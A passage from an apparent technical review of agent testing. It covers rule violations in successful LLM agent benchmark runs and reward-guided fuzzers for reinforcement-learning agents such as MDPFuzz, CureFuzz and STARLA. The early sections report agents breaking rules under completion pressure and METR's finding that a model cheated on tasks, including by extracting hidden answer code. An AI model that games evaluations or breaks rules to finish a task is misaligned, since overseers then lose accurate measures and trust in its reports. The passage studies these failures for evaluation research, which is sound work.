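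*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of newer models' successful runs, depending on the model and the task area. The runs came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, and GPT-5 checked each one for violations. As the agent in the shop tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79 per cent of runs, but in only 58 per cent without a violation. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68 to 16 per cent on the same measure, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model with a lower overall success rate.

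These percentages use a broad definition of a violation, which includes false statements to customers about the rules or flight data as well as forbidden actions. When judged only on whether its actions followed the rules, GPT-5 had violations in 9 per cent of all shop runs and 16 per cent of all airline runs, successful or not. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them, but that check can't reveal violations the judge missed.

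Some task scores already penalize certain rule violations. *NOMOS* (2026) explains that on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, an agent fails the task if it makes a forbidden cancellation that changes the final database. An agent can then break a rule and still score well only if the violation doesn't affect the scored result.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports much better compliance. Its agents work in customer-management software, and 165 of its tasks forbid particular actions or changes. Across 16 runs of these tasks, 91.2 per cent of the 2,640 trials passed every check for forbidden behaviour. In the other 232 trials, the agent broke a prohibition, and the benchmark counts these as failures. Even if all 232 had otherwise finished the task, they would make up only 12 per cent of all completions. The rate of successful violations therefore depends heavily on the tasks and on what the researchers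 count as a violation.

None of these studies ran a search, but the CRM-Agent-Bench figures give a rough idea of how well low scores would lead a tester to violations. Of the 876 failed trials, 232 (26 per cent) broke a prohibition, compared with 9 per cent of all trials. A tester who looked only at failures would therefore find violations at about three times the overall rate, though nearly three quarters of the failures would contain none. This gain depends on the benchmark's strict scoring. If the benchmark scored only completion, trials that finished the task but broke a prohibition would score high, and a tester looking only at failures would miss them.

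### When the full score requires a violation

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates a conflict between finishing a task and following a rule. An agent receives an ordinary work assignment that it can complete in full only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacks a signature. The best permitted outcome is to do part of the work, stop and report back. Every run with a full score therefore contains a violation, and a search for low task scores would tend to find the runs in which the agent obeyed the rule.

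The researchers tested 12 open models in nearly 14,000 runs. When the rule appeared in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2 per cent of runs on average. The rate rose to 43.6 per cent when the software instructed the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work if it stopped early. Under the same pressure, the models broke the rule in only 8.5 per cent of runs when the user stated it directly. In 98.3 per cent of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, so failure to see the rule doesn't explain the difference.

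Rates for individual models ranged from 1.0 to 89.7 per cent under pressure, so a built-in conflict doesn't make every agent break the rule. The study can't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues put one into every task that had a rule.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the same problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

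The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The spread shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, but not what share of successes involved cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives those runs the low score that a search would look for. But any cheating it doesn't detect remains in the data as a success.

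## Testers that search for low reward

A tool can search for low reward by ranking every episode by its return, as with the five highway drives. It can also compare each new test with the test it came from, or measure how much the return changes when the starting conditions shift slightly. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) does both, and several later tools build on its method.

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that makes new test inputs by randomly changing old ones. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a model of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The tool needs only the return and the states the agent passes through, so it also works on agents that learned by imitating an expert or from labelled examples.

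### How MDPFuzz picks and keeps tests

1. Draw configurations at random, for two hours in the original experiments. These form the pool.
2. Measure each configuration's sensitivity. Run the agent on it, shift the configuration slightly, run the agent again, and divide the absolute change in return by the size of the shift.
3. Pick a configuration from the pool, with a probability equal to its sensitivity divided by the total sensitivity of the pool.
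4. Mutate it at random, and check that the result is legal and that a better agent could still avoid a crash.
5. Run the agent on the new configuration. If the oracle reports a crash, save it in the list of failures.
6. If there was no crash, add the new configuration to the pool when its return is lower than its parent's, or when the agent went through a rare sequence of states. Otherwise discard it.
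7. Return to step 3 until the time runs out, which was 12 hours in the original experiments.

Reward therefore influences which tests the tool varies and which passing tests it keeps. Pang and colleagues state the assumption behind this design, that a low return suggests a high risk of catastrophic failure. They add that users can look for other kinds of failure if those failures bring reasonably low rewards.

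Sensitivity, a less obvious use of reward, measures how much the return changes when a test is shifted, regardless of whether it rises or falls. If the reward includes a large crash penalty, high sensitivity can indicate danger, because a shift that causes a crash also sharply lowers the return. The original test is then likely to be chosen as a parent for new tests. Without such a penalty, high sensitivity may only mean that the car spent more time stuck behind a lorry.

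### How MDPFuzz recognises a rare episode

Coverage, the second reason for keeping a test, doesn't depend on reward. For an episode with states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s₍M−1₎, the formula is

coverage = p(s₀) × the product of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) over all steps t from 0 to M − 2.

Here p(s₀) is how common the starting state has been in earlier episodes, and each fraction is how often the next state has followed the current one. A low product means the episode is unusual. The original experiments used a threshold of 0.01. If p(s₀) were 0.5 and the next two fractions were 0.2 and 0.05, the product would be 0.005, which is below the threshold, so MDPFuzz would keep the test.

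States are usually continuous in practice, so p is a probability density, which can be greater than 1. MDPFuzz estimates it with two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell-shaped curves), one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. After a rare episode, the tool updates both models so that similar episodes will get higher density estimates. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, an episode enters the pool with an estimated density of 0.008, which the update raises to 0.048.

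Pang and colleagues took 54 seconds to compare one new episode with 1,000 stored episodes, while the models took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many episodes had come before.

### Three iterations by hand

The earlier highway reward gives +1 for a fast step and −1 for a slow one, and a full drive has 100 steps. Suppose the pool contains three safe drives and every shift is the same size, so sensitivity is the change in return.

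| Test in the pool | Return | Return after a small shift | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | −20 | +20 | 40 | 80% |
| Lorry ahead | +60 | +50 | 10 | 20% |
| Open road | +100 | +100 | 0 | 0% |

In the first iteration, the tool picks the heavy-traffic test. The mutation moves the other vehicles closer together, and the car drives safely but very slowly, with a return of −40. That is lower than −20, so the tool adds the new test to the pool. If the new test's sensitivity is 30, the total rises to 80 and the chance of picking the lorry test falls to 12.5 per cent.

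In the second iteration, the tool picks the lorry test anyway. The mutation opens a gap beside the lorry, and the car speeds through it, missing the lorry by centimetres. This is the most dangerous drive so far, but its return is +80, higher than the parent's +60, so the new test does not qualify under the reward rule. The tool would still keep it if its coverage value were 0.004, but would discard it at 0.03.

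In the third iteration, the tool picks the lorry test again, and the car drives fast until it hits the lorry at step 70. The return is +70, again higher than the parent's, but the oracle reports a collision and the tool records it. The tool doesn't add the crash to the pool, so it won't vary this crash to find similar ones.

Comparing each test with its parent does less damage than ranking the whole pool by return. The published procedure never removes a test, so the lorry test stays available no matter how many slow drives are added to the pool. But the pool still fills with slower versions of old tests. The open-road test has a selection probability of zero, and the probability would still be zero if its car had passed within centimetres of another vehicle, as long as the shifted drive also earned +100.

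### What CureFuzz changes

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CureFuzz, a tool based on MDPFuzz that replaces the density models with a measure called curiosity. CureFuzz uses two neural networks of the same shape. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to imitate its output on the states that occur during testing. The imitation is worse for unfamiliar states, so the squared difference between the two outputs indicates how new a state is. An episode's curiosity score is the average of this difference over its states.

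CureFuzz then chooses which test to vary in proportion to an energy score:

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + λd,

where r is the return, i is the curiosity score, and α, β and λ are scaling factors. The last quantity, d, is the distance between the final states of the original episode and a slightly shifted one. It replaces MDPFuzz's sensitivity and makes no use of reward, so a fast near miss can earn energy if a small shift would end the drive somewhere quite different.

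CureFuzz still uses reward in two ways. A passing test joins the pool if its return is lower than its parent's or if its curiosity score exceeds a threshold. A low return also raises the energy directly. With α set to 0.01 for illustration, a slow, safe drive with a return of −100 gets 2.72 from the first term of the energy, and a fast near miss with a return of +100 gets 0.37. In this respect, CureFuzz is more exposed to a misleading reward than MDPFuzz, because it favours returns that are low in absolute terms, not only those lower than a parent's. But it keeps reward faults separate from failures, because He and colleagues don't count a low return as a failure unless something catastrophic also happens.

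He et al. ran CureFuzz and MDPFuzz for 12 hours on five agents and averaged the number of crashes over five repetitions. Pang et al. had tested MDPFuzz on the same five tasks.

| Agent | MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues | MDPFuzz, He and colleagues | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 162 | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 88 | 86 | 181 | 53 |
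| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 136 | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi (three agents sharing a space) | 81 | 52 | 85 | 29 |
| Bipedal Walker (two-legged robot) | 124 | 126 | 658 | 367 |

Without curiosity, CureFuzz still uses low return and the distance between final states, but it found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five agents, so novelty evidently contributed a great deal to its results. Part of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz may come from speed, since the testing budget was set in hours. On ACAS Xu, He and colleagues measured 0.23 seconds of calculation per test for MDPFuzz and 0.005 for CureFuzz, which leaves CureFuzz more time to run episodes.

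Neither study included random testing in its crash counts, so these figures can't show whether the tools find more crashes than random testing would. He and colleagues also reused Pang and colleagues' published code for MDPFuzz and for the mutations, and that code turned out to have faults.

### Rerunning MDPFuzz

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce the original results with the original code, then reimplemented the method from its published description. They mainly compared MDPFuzz with a version without coverage, which they call Fuzzer. Fuzzer keeps a passing test only if its return is lower than its parent's.

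The most serious bugs were in Coop Navi. The program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the episode ran and became the final state. MDPFuzz therefore mutated states from episodes that had already finished or crashed. The program also calculated a shifted starting state for the sensitivity measurement but never used it. In Bipedal Walker, about 20 per cent of the mutations changed nothing, because someone had disabled the check that the new terrain differed from the old.

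The code's coverage calculation also differed from the paper's. The code capped each fraction in the formula at 1, as if the densities were probabilities, and updated the models with only some of the states in an episode. Pang and colleagues defended the partial updates as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

The published code included Fuzzer only for Bipedal Walker, where it wasted time calculating coverage and then ignored the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues ran all their comparisons this way. That would help explain why the original paper reported far fewer crashes without coverage, since a slower Fuzzer runs fewer tests in 12 hours.

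With the bugs fixed, Fuzzer found more faults than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi, but fewer on CARLA. The original Coop Navi result reappeared only when at least one bug remained, which suggests that the bugs were present during the original evaluation. Outside CARLA, Fuzzer generally took less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12.

For the second stage, Mazouni and Gotlieb brought the number of tasks to seven by adding Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which the agent collects and delivers passengers. They also added random testing and gave every method 5,000 tests, so that the time spent on coverage no longer affected the number of tests. They repeated each run five times, or three times for CARLA.

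Fuzzer found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks. On ACAS Xu it found 175 per cent more, although its results there varied widely between repetitions. On CARLA it found 33 per cent more, reversing the result from the original code. On the other five tasks the two versions performed about equally. Coverage more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

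Poor settings probably don't explain the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three coverage thresholds, from 0.01 to 1, and saw little difference, because most coverage values were either close to zero or very large. They also tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and the weight of each update, and none was best across the tasks. They advise against MDPFuzz's coverage model, but not against every measure of novelty. CureFuzz's curiosity score takes less computation and also influences which test the tool varies next, so it could help where coverage didn't. Testing that would require rerunning CureFuzz with corrected code and a random baseline.

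### What the comparisons test

Fuzzer and MDPFuzz both choose parents by their sensitivity and keep variants with a lower return. They differ only in that MDPFuzz also uses coverage. Fuzzer's success in this comparison shows that coverage added nothing useful, but it is not evidence that reward guidance helps, because both versions use reward in the same ways.

The comparison with random testing comes closer to testing the effect of reward. Both fuzzers found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks. But they also differ from random testing in several ways. They vary earlier tests instead of drawing new ones, favour sensitive parents, and keep variants with a lower return. Isolating the effect of reward would require a fuzzer that makes the same mutations but picks parents and keeps variants without using the return. None of the three papers reports that experiment.

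The outcome also depends on whether the rewards penalised the failures the oracles checked for. Pang and colleagues say driving agents lose reward for collisions, but they don't give the rewards for ACAS Xu or Coop Navi. The Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, *Lunar Lander* and *Taxi* pages document the standard versions of those tasks.

| Task | What the oracle counts as a failure | What the reward does |
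|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Collision with a vehicle or building | Penalises collisions |
| ACAS Xu | Collision with another aircraft | Not stated |
| Coop Navi | Collision between agents | Not stated |
| Bipedal Walker | The robot falls | −100 |
| Lunar Lander | The lander crashes or leaves the visible area | −100 |
| Cart Pole | The pole tilts too far or the cart moves too far | No penalty, but an early end forfeits later points |
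| Taxi | Illegal pick-up or drop-off, or a collision | −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off; −1 for driving into a wall, the same as an ordinary move |

Where the reward is known, most of these failures lower the return. A search for low reward therefore suits these tasks much better than it suits the highway car, so beating random testing on them is weak evidence that the same tool would find the highway car's fast collisions. Even on these tasks, a failure doesn't always give the lowest return. The walking robot earns about 300 points for covering the whole course and loses 100 for falling. If the points are spread evenly over the course, a robot that falls halfway ends with about 50, more than a robot that stands still.

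The reward in Lunar Lander penalises exactly the failures that the oracle checks, yet this was the one task where the fuzzers did no better than random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb kept the landscape fixed and varied only the initial push on the lander. They then tested four million evenly spaced pushes and found that about 0.5 per cent led to a failure. These failures were clustered in certain regions, which should favour a search that makes small changes to promising tests. They see the fuzzers' result as a limitation of searching by mutation but do not identify its cause.

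The way the fuzzers use reward may partly explain this. The 100-point penalty applies only when the lander fails, and a mutated test that fails never joins the pool, so the only failing tests that can be mutated further are those drawn at random at the start. The penalty therefore guides the search mainly through the sensitivity measurement, which is high when only one of a test and its shifted version fails. Burning more fuel also lowers the return of a passing test, so the fuzzers may keep a variant for that reason even if it came no closer to crashing.

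## Where reward guides the search, says nothing or misleads

Until a search finds its first failure, it can only choose among tests that passed, so a search for low return depends on which passing tests have low returns. In the MDPFuzz replication by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, the fuzzers did no better than random testing on Lunar Lander, even though the reward penalised crashes. Lin and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They mapped how return varies with the starting conditions for four trained agents, then counted how many tests several tools needed to find a first failure.

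### Return across the starting conditions

The four agents fail rarely, between 56 times (Mountain Car) and 226 times (Cart Pole) in 100,000 random tests. Lin and colleagues ensured this by repeating the training until each agent failed at least once but fewer than 500 times. They also fixed the simulator's random numbers, so a given start always led to the same episode.

In three of the tasks, a few numbers describe a test: four in Cart Pole (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole), two in Lunar Lander (the sideways and vertical push at the start), and two in Mountain Car (the position and speed of the car). Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 random tests on each task and coloured every test by its return.

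In Cart Pole, every passing test had a return of 500, so the map has a single colour outside the failures. Researchers who study search algorithms call this kind of flat reward "neutrality". *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) explains that a mutation in such a flat region can alter a test without changing its fitness.

In Lunar Lander, passing tests vary in return, but many of those with low returns lie in the centre of the map, where the initial push is weak and the agent lands safely. The failures lie in the lower right, so the reward misleads a search for low return by directing it to the centre. In Mountain Car, the failures cluster near position −0.3 and speed zero, and the passing tests around them have low returns, so the same search leads to the failures.

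Humanoid is harder to plot, because a test consists of 47 small deviations from a standing pose. Lin and colleagues looked at all 1,081 pairs of these deviations and plotted the pair in which the failures clustered most. Some failures lie near tests with medium returns, but tests with high returns are nearby too. The plot shows only the 10,000 tests with the lowest returns out of 100,000 random tests, so "high" means high within the lowest tenth.

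### Tests needed to reach the first failure

The table compares these patterns with the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. Quality diversity search collects tests with different behaviour, and in this study it also selected for low returns. Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, doesn't use reward.

| Task | Low returns among passing tests | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality diversity | Random testing | Prior Random Testing |
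|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | None, all returns equal | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | In a safe central region | 616 | 614 | 567 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | Around the failures | 96 | 1,502 | 656 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | Mixed | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 | 1,261 | 525 |

All three reward-guided tools beat random testing on Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz needed about one test for every 23 that random testing needed. On Lunar Lander, the tools needed 6 to 16 per cent more tests than random testing, but this difference could be chance because averages over 20 repetitions vary by about a fifth. The misleading reward removed the benefit of guiding the search, but the study doesn't show that it made the search worse than random testing.

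The flat reward did much more harm. On Cart Pole, the reward-guided tools needed between three and five times as many tests as random testing. The fuzzers make new tests by slightly changing tests that passed, and the changed tests tend to pass too, while random testing draws from the whole range every time. Lin and colleagues measured how widely each tool spread 10,000 tests, using entropy, which is higher when tests are more spread out. On Cart Pole, random testing scored 0.21, the two fuzzers −0.31 and quality diversity −4.35.

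Flat reward causes another problem for MDPFuzz. It picks tests in proportion to their sensitivity, which is zero whenever a test and its shifted copy both pass. If every test in the pool has zero sensitivity, the selection formula divides zero by zero, and Mazouni and colleagues found that the original code doesn't handle this case. A passing variant also can't have a lower return than its parent, so only the coverage rule can add tests to the pool.

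Concentrating tests in the wrong region can make failures slower to find even when reward does not guide the search. Lin and colleagues also ran G-Model, which generates tests with a diffusion model and does not use return. It needed 658 tests on Cart Pole, again more than random testing. On Mountain Car it found a failure in only one of 20 repetitions, although each could run to 100,000 tests. G-Model tends to produce tests at the edges of the range, and the Mountain Car failures are near the middle. Poor results for a reward-guided tool may therefore come partly from how it generates tests.

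The spread of the tests, again measured by entropy, helps explain the gap between MDPFuzz and CureFuzz on Mountain Car. MDPFuzz concentrated its tests in a ring that matches the low returns on the map, with an entropy of −0.57. CureFuzz's entropy was −0.01, close to random testing's 0.02, and its testing effort was also much closer to that of random testing. A strong preference for low return helps the search if low returns occur where the faults are.

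On Humanoid, MDPFuzz and random testing needed almost the same number of tests on average. In its worst repetition, however, random testing needed 3,069 tests, while MDPFuzz needed 5,135, CureFuzz 7,858 and quality diversity 7,992. The reward-guided tools were quick in some repetitions and very slow in others, as the mixed map suggests they would be. Lin and colleagues ran MDPFuzz without its density models here, because the models took about 553 seconds to analyse one test and preparing 2,000 tests would have taken more than 12 days.

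### How Prior Random Testing picks a test

Prior Random Testing combines even spacing with a person's judgement about which starts are hardest. It needs neither the returns nor the verdicts of earlier tests, so it can generate a whole test set before the agent runs.

Suppose a test is a single number between 0 and 1, and the set already contains 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method picks the point farthest from its nearest existing test. That point is 1, which is 0.3 away from 0.7. The test after that goes at 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7. The method tends to pick the ends of the range early because a test there has neighbours on only one side.

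The placement is slightly random. A setting called λ controls how close the new test is to the ideal point. At λ = 1, every position in the gap is equally likely. Lin and colleagues used λ = 20, which places a test in a gap within 5 per cent of the gap's width from the midpoint about 89 per cent of the time. When a test has several numbers, the method first chooses a value for the number with the widest gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with a similar value and repeats the procedure for the remaining numbers.

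A human judgement about which starts are hardest determines which region the method tries first. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Humanoid, the hardest starts should be at the edges of the range, with the strongest push or the largest tilt, so the normal order already suits them. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be in the middle of the range, at the bottom of the valley with no speed. Lin and colleagues therefore rearrange the tests after generating them. On a range from 0 to 1, a value t in the lower half becomes 0.5 − t, and a value in the upper half becomes 1.5 − t. This moves both ends of the range to 0.5 and keeps the tests evenly spaced.

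This took about an eighth as many tests as random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a fifth as many on Mountain Car and two fifths as many on Humanoid. Lin and colleagues were slightly wrong about Mountain Car, where they named position −0.5 but the failures were near −0.3. MDPFuzz needed fewer tests there than Prior Random Testing but took longer, at 4.7 seconds against 2.2.

The experiment has no version with only the even spacing or only the judgement, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gain. The judgement also depends on the range the tester chooses. In Lunar Lander, the "hardest" starts are at the edge of that range because the tester decided not to push any harder. For the CARLA driving simulator, Lin and colleagues suggest putting more vehicles on the road, but a tester would still have to choose their positions and routes.

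Prior Random Testing thus uses information that the other tools don't have. Its lead over MDPFuzz on Cart Pole is a good reason to use such information when it exists. Comparing MDPFuzz with random testing is a fairer way to judge whether reward helped.

### What the counts leave out

The table's counts leave out 2,000 random tests that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each received before counting began, all of which the agent had passed. Including them raises MDPFuzz's count on Mountain Car from 96 to 2,096, about as many as random testing needed.

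A tester who starts with nothing would usually not get as far as the fuzzing. The failure rates give the chance that 2,000 random tests include at least one failure:

| Task | Chance of a failure in 2,000 random tests |
|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 99% |
| Lunar Lander | 96% |
| Humanoid | 89% |
| Mountain Car | 67% |

The fuzzers' figures therefore apply only to a tester who has run 2,000 random tests, all of which passed, and is deciding what to do next. Random testing doesn't benefit from the tests already run, so on Mountain Car it would still need about 1,800 more on average, while MDPFuzz would need about 96. For a tester starting from nothing, quality diversity gives better evidence, because its test count includes its preparation. On Mountain Car it needed 656 tests against 2,177, so reward guidance probably did save tests there.

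Lin and colleagues used significance tests to compare each tool with Prior Random Testing, not with random testing. On Humanoid, even Prior Random Testing's advantage was uncertain, with p-values of 0.21 against CureFuzz and 0.17 against quality diversity. If there were no real difference, gaps at least that large would appear in roughly one experiment in five.

Counting only the first failure puts some tools at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually judge these tools by the total number of failures, and that many of the tools are good at exploiting a cluster of failures once they reach it. Mazouni and colleagues counted every fault in 5,000 tests, including the 1,000 used for preparation, and found that the fuzzers beat random testing on Cart Pole. Their Cart Pole agent was probably weaker too. They describe Lunar Lander, with a failure rate of about 0.5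 per cent, as by far their hardest testing task, which suggests that the Cart Pole agent failed more often than that.

Even when the reward is flat, sensitivity could be useful for testing a weaker agent. If the pool contains a passing test whose shifted copy fails, that test has a high sensitivity while most others have none, so MDPFuzz will pick it repeatedly. This may be how the fuzzers found so many faults in the replication. Sensitivity would help less with an agent that fails so rarely that no test in the pool has a failing shifted copy.

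The benefit on Mountain Car was smaller in a second study, which counted crashes differently. Kang and colleagues recorded all valid crashes in 12 hours on an agent that failed on about 1.1 per cent of random starts, and varied only the car's position. MDPFuzz found 1.31 crashes per 100 tests and random testing found 0.91, a ratio of about 1.4. Random testing ran more tests in the same time, so the totals were nearly equal, at 5,861 and 5,731. The two studies also used different agents and different versions of the tool, so the drop from a factor of 23 to 1.4 can't be attributed to the counting method alone. The smaller ratio does show that a tester shouldn't expect a factor of 23 in general.

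### Failing tests still had the lowest returns

Lin and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage is clearest where reward is uninformative or misleading. The maps show that the failing tests have the lowest returns, so this conclusion is not evidence about collisions that earn a high reward. Reward is uninformative or misleading there because of how return varies among the tests that passed.

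Under the rules of Cart Pole and Mountain Car, every failure scores below every pass. A Lunar Lander crash loses 100 points. Sorting the finished tests in these tasks by return would therefore put the failures at the bottom. On the highway, a fast drive that ends in a collision scores above a slow, safe one, so the same sorting would hide the failure among the passes. The study therefore measures how reward-guided search performs when the reward ranks failures more or less correctly, and even then the search did much worse than random testing on Cart Pole.

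In Humanoid, the robot earns points at every step for staying upright and for moving forward, so one that runs fast and falls just before the end might outscore one that shuffles along for all 1,000 steps. The map would not show such a failure, because it contains only the lowest tenth of the returns.

Mountain Car, where reward helped most, is nearly an ideal case because the return shows exactly how close a passing test came to failing. The agent loses one point per step and has a limit of 200 steps, so a return of −190 means that the car had ten steps to spare. Good results on this task are weak evidence that reward would help as much when it measures something else, such as speed.

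Lin and colleagues say they used the continuous version of Mountain Car but describe a reward of −1 per step, so it is unclear which reward the agent received. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the standard reward for that version is +100 at the goal and −0.1 times the square of the action at each step, where the action lies between −1 and 1. With that reward, an agent using full force for 200 steps would lose only 20 points, so every pass would score at least 80 and every failure at most 0. Failures would still rank lowest, but a slow climb with gentle actions could outscore a fast one at full force, so the return would no longer measure how many steps the agent had left.

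### Checking a reward before using it

A tester can use random tests to find out which of these patterns applies before building a search around return. The tester needs those tests anyway as a baseline.

1. Compare the returns of the passing tests. If they are all the same or nearly so, return can't guide the search, and the tester should leave it out.
2. Compare the failing tests with the passing ones. If many passing tests score lower than the failures, as on the highway, the search will prefer those passing tests even after it has found a failure.
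3. For each passing test, measure the distance between its configuration and the nearest failing one, after rescaling every number to the same range. Then calculate the correlation between distance and return.

The third step adapts "fitness distance correlation", a measure that Forrest and Jones (1995) introduced. They used its sign and size to predict how well a genetic algorithm would do on problems whose best solutions were already known. Here, the known failures replace those solutions. If the correlation is positive, returns fall as tests get closer to a failure, so a search for low return is likely to move toward failures. If it is negative, the search is likely to move away from them.

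The following numbers are made up to show the calculation for five passing tests under three rewards.

| Distance to nearest failure | Return, reward 1 | Return, reward 2 | Return, reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −190 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.2 | −160 | 500 | 240 |
| 0.3 | −165 | 500 | 255 |
| 0.4 | −130 | 500 | 190 |
| 0.5 | −120 | 500 | 180 |
| Correlation | +0.95 | undefined | −0.85 |

A search could use reward 1 as a guide. Reward 2 is the same for every test, so it can't guide the search, and no correlation can be calculated for it. Reward 3 would mislead the search, which would start from the tests at 0.4 and 0.5, the two farthest from any failure.

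A single correlation can be misleading. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) examines a problem that is easy for a genetic algorithm although fitness and distance are unrelated, so a value near zero doesn't prove that a search will fail. The value can also be near zero because returns fall towards one group of failures and rise towards another. It therefore helps to look separately at the passing tests with the lowest returns, since the search will vary these. In Lin and colleagues' Lunar Lander map, many of them would be in the centre, away from the failures.

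The second and third steps need at least one failure, which a tester with a good agent lacks. Failures from another agent on the same task may substitute. Across Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues compared agents trained with a total of eight algorithms. Within each task, the agents had clusters of failures in similar regions and some scattered failures. Lin and colleagues used Prior Random Testing, which favours the regions where they expected failures, so the agreement may look somewhat stronger than it is. The borrowed failures can show where to measure distance, but the returns must come from the agent under test.

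Distance also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Trying two values for each of Humanoid's 47 numbers would take about 140 trillion tests, so even the nearest known failure may be far from every passing test. A direct trial is more informative in such a task. The tester takes the 100 passing tests with the lowest returns and another 100 at random, makes the same number of variants of each in the same way, and counts the failures. The groups differ only in how the tester chose the original tests, so the tester can attribute a clear difference in failures to return. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 tests, each group needs several thousand variants for a useful comparison. If the tester cannot run that many, the tester has no evidence that return helps, and random testing is the safer choice.

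## Adding fault probability and action certainty to reward

When return alone guides a search badly, a tester can add other objectives to it. Zolfagharian and colleagues, who devised the highway example, did this in a tool called STARLA (Search-based Testing Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents). STARLA is a genetic algorithm that evolves whole episodes to find functional faults. It scores each episode on its return, the predicted probability that it contains a fault, and how strongly the agent preferred the actions it took.

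### Three numbers to lower

For an episode e, STARLA tries to lower each of these:

- f₁(e) = r(e), the return.
- f₂(e) = 1 − P(e), where P(e) is the predicted probability that the episode contains a functional fault.
- f₃(e) = the average, over all steps, of the gap between the probability of the action the agent chose and the probability of its next most likely action.

The fault probability is meant to catch fast, dangerous drives. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a car that goes so far above 60 miles per hour that it becomes hard to control. Its return is high, but f₂ is low because a collision is likely. The table applies the objectives to three safe drives from the highway example. The returns are the same as before, and the other figures are invented.

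| Drive | f₁ (return) | Predicted fault probability | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 25 mph throughout | −100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| B: just above 60 mph, wide gaps | +100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| D: far above 60 mph, near miss | +100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

B and D have the same return, but D is far better on f₂. A, the lowest on return, is the worst on f₂.

The certainty objective, f₃, takes a short calculation. Suppose an episode has three steps, and the agent assigns these probabilities to its two most likely actions:

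| Step | Chosen action | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go straight, 0.70 | Do nothing, 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Go straight, 0.40 | Turn left, 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Turn left, 0.50 | Go straight, 0.20 | 0.30 |

The gaps add up to 0.90, so f₃ is 0.30. At step 2 the agent almost turned left, and a slight change in what it observes could send the car into the next lane. Zolfagharian and colleagues want the search to keep such episodes because a small mutation can lead the agent to new states.

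An agent can have low certainty without being in danger. On an empty road, staying in lane and changing lanes may be equally good, so it is sensible for the agent to rate them equally. The average also hides a single step with low certainty, even though that step may decide whether the car crashes. If a drive has 99 steps with a gap of 0.55 and one with a gap of 0.05, f₃ is 0.545, compared with 0.55 without the low step.

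### From Q-values to a fault probability

STARLA estimates P(e) with a classifier that uses the agent's Q-values rather than using positions or speeds directly. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect from a given state to the end of the episode if it takes a given action. A Q-learning agent calculates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest one.

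An environment can have hundreds of thousands of distinct states, too many for a classifier to learn about individually. STARLA therefore groups them into abstract states by rounding the Q-values into buckets of size d. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉,

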